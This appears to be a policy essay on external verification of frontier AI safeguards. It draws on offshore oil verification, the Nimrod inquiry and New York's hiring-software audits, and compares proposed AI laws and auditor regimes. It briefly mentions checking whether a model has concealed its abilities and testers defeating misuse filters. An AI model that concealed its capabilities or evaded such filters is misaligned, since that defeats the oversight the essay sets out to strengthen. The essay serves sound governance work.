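The "line of sight" test that Potter and Holroyd describe is meant to reveal where a check has lost contact with the danger. They call it the "acid test" of a verification scheme. An HSE inspector might use it on the temporary refuge, starting from a fictional set of documents:

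1. The hazard is a fire on the process deck that sends smoke towards the refuge.
2. According to the safety case, the crew can shelter for an hour because dampers shut off the ventilation when detectors sense smoke.
3. The performance standard requires the dampers to "operate satisfactorily".
4. Once a year, a technician shuts the dampers with a button beside them.
5. The verifier confirms each year that there is a signed test sheet.

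Nobody has tested whether smoke at the air intake shuts the dampers, or how much smoke gets past them once they are shut, so the company has no evidence for the hour it promises in the safety case. An auditor of the paperwork would still find nothing wrong, because nobody has skipped a step.

Potter and Holroyd recommend open-ended questions. An inspector who asked "Do you test the dampers?" would get a truthful yes, but asking "How do you know the crew would have an hour?" would lead the inspector to the missing test. HSE's specialists question the verifier as well as the duty holder, since a verifier who is no longer thinking about the hazard cannot comment on whether the list of elements is complete. An inspector checking an AI developer's misuse filter could ask how the company knows that a contractor's request reaches the classifiers.

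In the pilot project, HSE's team followed only two or three hazards on each installation. If a fifth of an installation's hazards had a broken link, three chosen at random would include at least one such hazard only about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The team therefore looked for hazards that seemed badly managed. This makes the method efficient at finding faults, but a clean result gives little information about the hazards the team did not follow. Potter and Holroyd report that the approach consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they don't say how many faults it uncovered or compare it with ordinary inspections. HSE both ran the pilot and paid for the paper.

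### Has verification prevented accidents?

After the Macondo blowout, the trade body Oil and Gas UK told Parliament that verification made such an event less likely in British waters. HSE had funded a study, RR397, of what verification achieved. The researchers tried to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of the old certificates of fitness, assuming that certification would otherwise have continued. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* explains that they had too little cost data and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes.

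The effect of verification was hard to isolate because so much else had changed. In less than ten years, the industry had acquired a new regulator, safety cases and new rules on riser valves, while low oil prices had led companies to spend less on maintenance. Verification also applied across the industry, so there were no installations still under certification to compare against. The researchers instead interviewed people involved in the system, which gave them a subjective comparison of the two regimes and a set of recommended improvements. Interviews can help identify where a process fails, but they can't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

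A government that introduced verification for AI could avoid some of this difficulty by recording safeguard failures for a year or two beforehand, then bringing developers into the scheme at different times. The comparison would still be rough, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

*Next Generation Verifiers* (Nawaz, 2025) says that no major accident has been reported on the UK shelf since the safety case regulations of 1992, and cites this as support for the belief that such regulations reduce accidents. The claim holds only for large disasters, because the legal term "major accident" also covers near-disasters in which nobody is hurt. HSE says that many isolation failures have had the potential to cause major accidents.

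Even for disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, 33 quiet years are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that the old regime would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, and that the new rules made no difference at all. The chance of none in 33 years would be

e^(−33/25) ≈ 0.27, or 27%

Even a useless reform would have had a better than one-in-four chance of being followed by the same clean record. By the 3/n rule, 33 years without a disaster can rule out only rates above about one disaster every 11 years.

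Smaller leaks are more informative because there are more of them. Significant and major releases fell steadily until 2005–06, stopped falling for two years, and then started to fall again. There were still about 60 significant releases a year in 2009. Verification can't explain the whole fall, because HSE also investigated every reported release in a special campaign in 2000 and 2001. The fall suggests that the regime as a whole probably made the North Sea safer, but how much verification contributed is unknown.

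### A safety case with an independent adviser

The Royal Air Force Nimrod's long record of safe flight helped turn its safety case into paperwork. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no fire suppression system. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009.

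BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly reduced, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

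The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's judgement that this assumption made the safety case essentially a "tickbox" exercise. Anyone who already believes the conclusion has little reason to look hard at the evidence. QinetiQ's independence did not prevent this, and the review held the company partly responsible for the safety case's failure.

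Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote them at great length, sometimes without having seen the equipment, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Audits tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen had heard much the same in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

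Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed services to write their own, keep them short, and give front-line crews and engineers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. His objection to outsourcing does not apply to offshore verification, in which the duty holder is supposed to do the thinking and an outsider checks it. But Richardson and Bowker report that many duty holders hire consultants to draft their performance standards. That works only if the duty holder's own engineers take part.

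AI developers could easily make the "safe anyway" mistake, because a model may already be in wide use when outsiders review the case that it is safe. Claude Opus 4.6 was already in wide use when METR reviewed Anthropic's report. Weeks of use without a major incident were fair evidence about dangers that would show up quickly, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. The Nimrod's 30 years of use had not revealed the failure that proved fatal.

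### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. Discrimination by hiring software is a much smaller danger than a biological attack, but researchers and officials have been able to study how these audits work in practice.

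The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. US employment regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for published audits and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and only 11 had posted both. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide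 Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives a similarly low count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own use qualifies, so two companies with identical software can reach different answers and both be right. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, have decided the law did not cover it, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that replied to their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

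Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These accounts are recollections, not a count, but they are consistent with the clients' incentives. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a larger discrimination case.

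Auditors could also follow the rules exactly and miss serious bias. For tools that give each applicant a score, the revised rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20, it interviews 20% of the men and none of the women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which performs these audits. One of the company's published audits gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

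The rules also don't specify what the auditor has to examine. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit might cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or only part of that decision.

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office.

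Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and publication. The comptroller did not establish that all 17 were violations. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the department had not looked at those that had published nothing.

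The department relied mainly on complaints, and very few arrived. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, an applicant rejected by software may not know that a tool was involved. The city has since agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an office that relies on complaints and receives almost none would see little evidence either way.

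The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and others have had to measure what their software does. But nobody can tell from the published audits whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

### Keeping the checks off paper

These cases support some safeguards more firmly than others. None of the offshore or New York evidence comes from a controlled trial, so "supported" in the table means that inspectors or researchers saw checks fail where the safeguard was missing, or work better where it was present. "Plausible" means that the safeguard makes sense but the evidence for it is mostly opinion or inference.

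| Safeguard | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Give each standard a measurable limit that fits the particular system | KP3 and the 2009 review found that companies and verifiers could not check vague standards | Supported |
| Test the whole chain from detection to action | HSE linked too few full-loop tests to lower reliability | Supported |
| Have someone else repeat a sample of the checks | The comptroller found 17 potential problems where the city had found one; false reports fell in the Gujarat trial, which combined repeat checks with other reforms | Supported |
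| Trace a few severe hazards through to the verifier's actual check | HSE's pilot, without a comparison group | Plausible |
| Require a recorded reason when a firm decides that a rule does not apply | New York's missing audits had no single explanation | Plausible |
| Mark untested items separately from items that passed | HSE's white grade in KP3 | Plausible |
| Involve the people who run the system | Nimrod crews and engineers had no part in their safety case | Plausible |
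| Keep the safety case short | Haddon-Cave's judgement from the Nimrod inquiry | Plausible |

A measurable limit helps only if auditors measure the right thing. New York's auditors had an exact formula, but it could miss an employer that interviewed no women. An AI filter's score on a fixed set of requests can mislead in the same way. Tracing the hazard would help, because someone would have to explain why a good score should mean less danger.

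Repeat checks are probably the best place to start. The comptroller's staff found the 17 problems by looking at the same companies again, more carefully, without needing a new law or better auditors. For AI, whoever orders the repeat checks should choose the sample only after the first report is finished, so that nobody knows in advance which results will be checked again.

The rule on scope matters for AI because developers word their safety frameworks vaguely and largely decide for themselves which models and safeguards those frameworks cover. Offshore law avoids null compliance by requiring a safety case and a list of elements for every installation, so a duty holder that lacks either has broken the law. *Null Compliance* recommends something similar for hiring tools, where the duty would depend on what a tool produces, not on how an employer says it uses the tool. For frontier AI, the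 duty could be triggered by an event that outsiders can see, such as the public release of a model. A developer that thought a model needed no critical safeguards would then have to file a statement saying so and giving its reasons, which a verifier could challenge. Models that a company uses only internally would need a different trigger, since outsiders may not know they exist.

If a bad result exposes a company to lawsuits, its lawyers may advise it to publish nothing or to avoid the test. Keeping reports private, as offshore verifiers do, removes some of that fear but leaves the public unable to check the results. A compromise could protect developers from liability for reporting a fault, but not for any harm the fault causes. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered New York's employers this kind of protection, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would lead them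 to publish the missing audits.

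## What authority and expertise would AI verifiers need behind them?

An offshore verifier can report a stuck valve but cannot stop production. HSE has that power, and a platform cannot start up until HSE has accepted its safety case. An AI verifier with the same limited role would need an authority with similar powers behind it. As of December 2026, several governments hold some of these powers over AI developers, but none combines them as HSE does.

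### Who can hold back a model now?

The US government already holds back some AI models, though no statute sets out how. This began in June 2026, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), when the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. By August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* described such interventions as regular and their criteria as unspecified. Without specified criteria, a verifier cannot know what evidence would get a model released, which makes it hard to connect outside checks to these interventions.

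The administration's written agreement with the companies is much gentler. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

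According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore start a month before the company must have a standard to audit against. This might help if the auditor comments on the draft standards, as an offshore verifier comments on the list of safety-critical elements. But the company can ignore the comments, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines covers the auditor's qualifications or access.

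### What Europe, California and New York require

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to use outside testers.

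The EU's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they search publicly and cannot find anyone qualified. A shortage of evaluators can therefore release companies from this duty.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release. A company that has signed the code sends the Commission a report on the model's risks around the time of release and need not wait for an answer.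 The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over an accident inside a company's test environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the state could penalize a false claim about a safeguard only if someone discovered that it was false.

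New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature made it similar to California's law. The main differences are that it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It does not require an audit, and neither state's law lets officials block a model.

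Legislators in both states had considered going further. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act would have done the same, and a draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

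### What Congress and others have proposed

Three bills to regulate frontier AI are now before Congress or in draft. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It provided for independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the act would also have taken precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing.

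That kind of provision had already caused trouble for an earlier draft from the same two sponsors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Neither her version nor the two newer bills would override stronger state laws.

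*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before release. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on private bodies called independent verification organisations to do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of those sponsors, says it would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

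Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic kept up its autumn 2026 pace, it would release about eight more generations of models before the evaluators started work.

Developers have their own proposals. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

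Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify developers against safety plans that those bodies wrote. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations is similar, except that the government would decide which outcomes count as safe.

| Law or proposal | Who checks? | Who sets the standard? | Who can block a model? |
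|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company | The company | Nobody, under the accord |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code; the Commission can also evaluate | The Act in general terms; the developer in detail | The Commission, though it does not approve releases |
| California and New York | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
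| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, through its approval process | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The law would require risk assessments | The government, including during training |
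| ARI | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers | The regulator | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| SB 813 | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies, in plans approved by the state | Nobody, though a body could withdraw its certificate |

Several of these designs lack either a safety standard or the power to block a release. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without defining how safe a model has to be, so officials would still have to improvise their reasons for blocking one. SB 813 would have produced standards but given nobody the power to enforce them by stopping a release.

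In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a system needs a capable institution to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied. The finding concerns only protection against theft and sabotage, but it fits New York's hiring audits, which had a precise formula and hardly any enforcement.

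### The case for private verifiers

Private bodies can pay more than a government agency, hire faster and change their methods without new regulations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will not work for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be held accountable for real-world results. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments alone would have the necessary skill, capacity and agility.

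Another reason is political: a private verifier has to please clients, but a government examiner works for elected officials who may favour one company or want a particular model for the armed forces. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the White House accord, and the director's agencies have obvious uses for a model that is good at hacking. An official could have sound reasons to want such a model held back or released that have little to do with whether its safeguards work.

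However, if developers choose among competing verifiers, the verifiers gain by being lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. SB 813 would have strengthened this incentive, because a certificate would have given the developer protection in court. Freedman's proposal would hold verifiers accountable for outcomes, but catastrophes are so rare that a lenient firm could prosper for decades before one exposed it.

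### The case for government examiners

An examiner with statutory powers can demand access instead of relying on the developer's goodwill. In response to a blueprint that assumes a new private market of assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. It also warns that an agency can enforce a rule requiring assessment before release only as far as its staff and tools allow. An agency that cannot keep up would have to delay every model or approve some it had barely examined.

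ARI would start with the government because it sees no healthy private market yet. Its plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and models acting on their own. One group would test the models. Another would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams assigned to the largest American banks.

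Private verifiers could join later, one area at a time, once the regulator certified that enough of them were qualified. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the company. In the third, two private verifiers would examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. For example, if the developer's choice reported a filter miss rate of 0.5% and the assigned verifier reported 6%, the regulator could start asking questions before knowing which was right.

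Even then, the government would carry out some of the examinations itself in every area and every cycle, because its staff would otherwise gradually lose the ability to tell good work from bad. ARI would also always judge for itself whether a company's framework is adequate. A private verifier could confirm that a filter scores every exchange, as the framework promises, but only the regulator would decide whether such a filter protects the public well enough.

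Government examiners are not always thorough, as the Piper Alpha inspections and New York City's reviews of hiring audits showed. Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also most burdensome for companies. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the options side by side on AI developers.

ARI's design answers the most objections of this kind, but it would take the longest to mature. Its first phase resembles the SAFE AI Act, and the success of both would depend on whether the government can recruit.

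### Who checks the checkers?

Since 1996, offshore duty holders have had to decide who is fit to verify their installations. This is manageable because the four main verifiers of operating installations are well established. An AI developer would often be choosing among firms with a few years' history, and it might not object to an inexperienced one. This is a good reason to have public accreditation of AI verifiers, as the North Sea did when the government approved certifying authorities.

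Brundage and colleagues propose that organisations in the field set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities, so that someone could qualify to test a biological misuse filter without also being an expert on data centre security. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

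ARI uses the same accounting board as its model but would put the regulator in charge. Only the government could grant or withdraw accreditation, and verifiers would have no part in running the system. This guards against auditors and developers writing lenient rules together. But a non-profit could probably revise a test method in weeks, while a federal agency might need months. It would be reasonable for the non-profit to maintain the test methods and the regulator to handle accreditation, since a slow decision about who may audit does less harm than an outdated test.

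The same proposals differ on how far the law should protect verifiers who make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, because one lawsuit could ruin a small firm. ARI would allow such protection as long as government examiners also examine the same things, and would reduce it once the public depends mainly on private verifiers. Passing an examination would not give developers immunity, just as a verifier's approval is not enough to protect an offshore duty holder.

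### Are there enough qualified people?

If each of the six companies in the White House accord had a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic for each of ARI's five areas, the total would be

6 companies × 5 areas × 6 people = 180 people

ARI's second phase, with a government team and a private team for each area, would need 360 evaluators. The number could be lower, because one team might cover two areas or move between companies, and Nvidia may need fewer evaluators than OpenAI. It could be higher once replacements and training are included. Either way, a law that took effect immediately would require recruiting a large share of the few hundred people worldwide who did this work full time in early 2026, including those who now publish independent research.

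Rules on independence make the shortage worse. ARI wants verifiers and government examination teams to rotate periodically, with limits on staff moving between examiners and developers. Rotation prevents overly close relationships but also removes people who have just learned how a company's systems work. Offshore, HSE can rely on engineers who have spent decades on similar platforms, while a specialist in AI monitoring may have only two or three years of relevant experience because the methods are new.

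Recruiting experts is partly a matter of money. ARI suggests that the government use the national laboratories' special hiring and pay rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia or subcontract, so that a small group of biologists can contribute to an audit without building an auditing company. They also want audits automated where possible, to free scarce experts to design new attacks.

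A regulator could start by requiring coverage checks, such as whether a filter runs on every listed route, because these need careful software engineers, of whom there are many. It could phase in checks on whether a model has concealed its abilities, since the specialists who can judge that are rare.

### Keeping secrets without hiding results

Developers have fair reasons to keep some findings private. A report that explains exactly how testers defeated a biological filter could help an attacker, and details of training methods could help a competitor. But secrecy can also remove the evidence readers need most, as it did when Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

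A regulator would help because it can receive information that the public cannot. ARI proposes that developers file confidential reports every quarter on how much AI research they have automated, and file again within four business days of any major change. The public would get summaries of the least commercially sensitive part, on safety and oversight, and periodic reports that combine the companies' figures. With only about five companies, the combined figures would need care, because if two companies did most of the automated research, each could estimate the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

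Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI tool could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though someone would have to check the summary. The full report would go to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators, and the public would get a shorter version.

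SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a published document. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. An AI verification law could build on this rule by requiring the verifier to state whether the redactions change the conclusion. Readers would then know whether the full document supports the same conclusion as the public version, even if they could not read the redacted parts.

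### How safe is safe enough?

Offshore verifiers work within a law that sets, at least in outline, how far risk must be reduced. A duty holder must reduce the risk of a major accident to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). An English court explained the idea in 1949, in a case about a death in a coal mine. A company must take a safety measure unless its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If HSE prosecutes, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

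Suppose a fire severe enough to kill all 100 people on a platform has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and better smoke dampers would halve that chance. The dampers would save an average of 100 × 1/20,000 = 0.005 lives a year, or 0.1 over twenty years. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. Dampers costing £100,000 are clearly required. At £300,000 they probably still are, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. At £5 million they probably are not. HSE also uses rough outer limits, generally treating a worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

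Nobody has agreed on anything similar for frontier AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it does not say how unlikely such an event must be. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from FPF, notes that the June 2026 federal draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The EU's code lets each developer decide which risks it finds acceptable but requires it to justify the choice. ARI complained in the summer of 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, but its own plan would leave a regulator to define what counts as adequate.

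Copying the ALARP duty into an AI law would not settle which safeguards a company must adopt, because the calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. Consider a safeguard that would halve the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. If the chance is one in a million a year, the safeguard saves an average of half a life a year, worth £1 million. If the chance is one in a thousand, it saves an average of 500 lives a year, worth £1 billion. Experts could honestly disagree by that much. If the safeguard cost £50 million a year, a company that trusted the lower estimate would reject it, while a regulator that trusted the higher one would require it. Delay also counts against a safeguard, so the same disagreement would arise over Amodei's suggestion that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

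In practice, though, offshore companies rarely do this calculation from scratch. They usually start from established good practice and have to justify falling short of it. That part of ALARP would be easier to transfer to AI, because it doesn't require estimating how likely a catastrophe is. ARI's proposal for a rising minimum has a similar effect. When one developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator can require it of all developers in the next cycle, and the margin of safety must not fall below the level already set.

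A regulator could require each AI developer to adopt the safeguards its competitors already use, or explain in writing why the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Stelling and colleagues found that many developers lack practices that a competitor already follows, so such a rule could lead to many improvements. The verifier could check whether each safeguard is in place and leave the regulator to judge the developer's explanation. However, the whole industry may be doing too little, in which case even its best practice would be inadequate.
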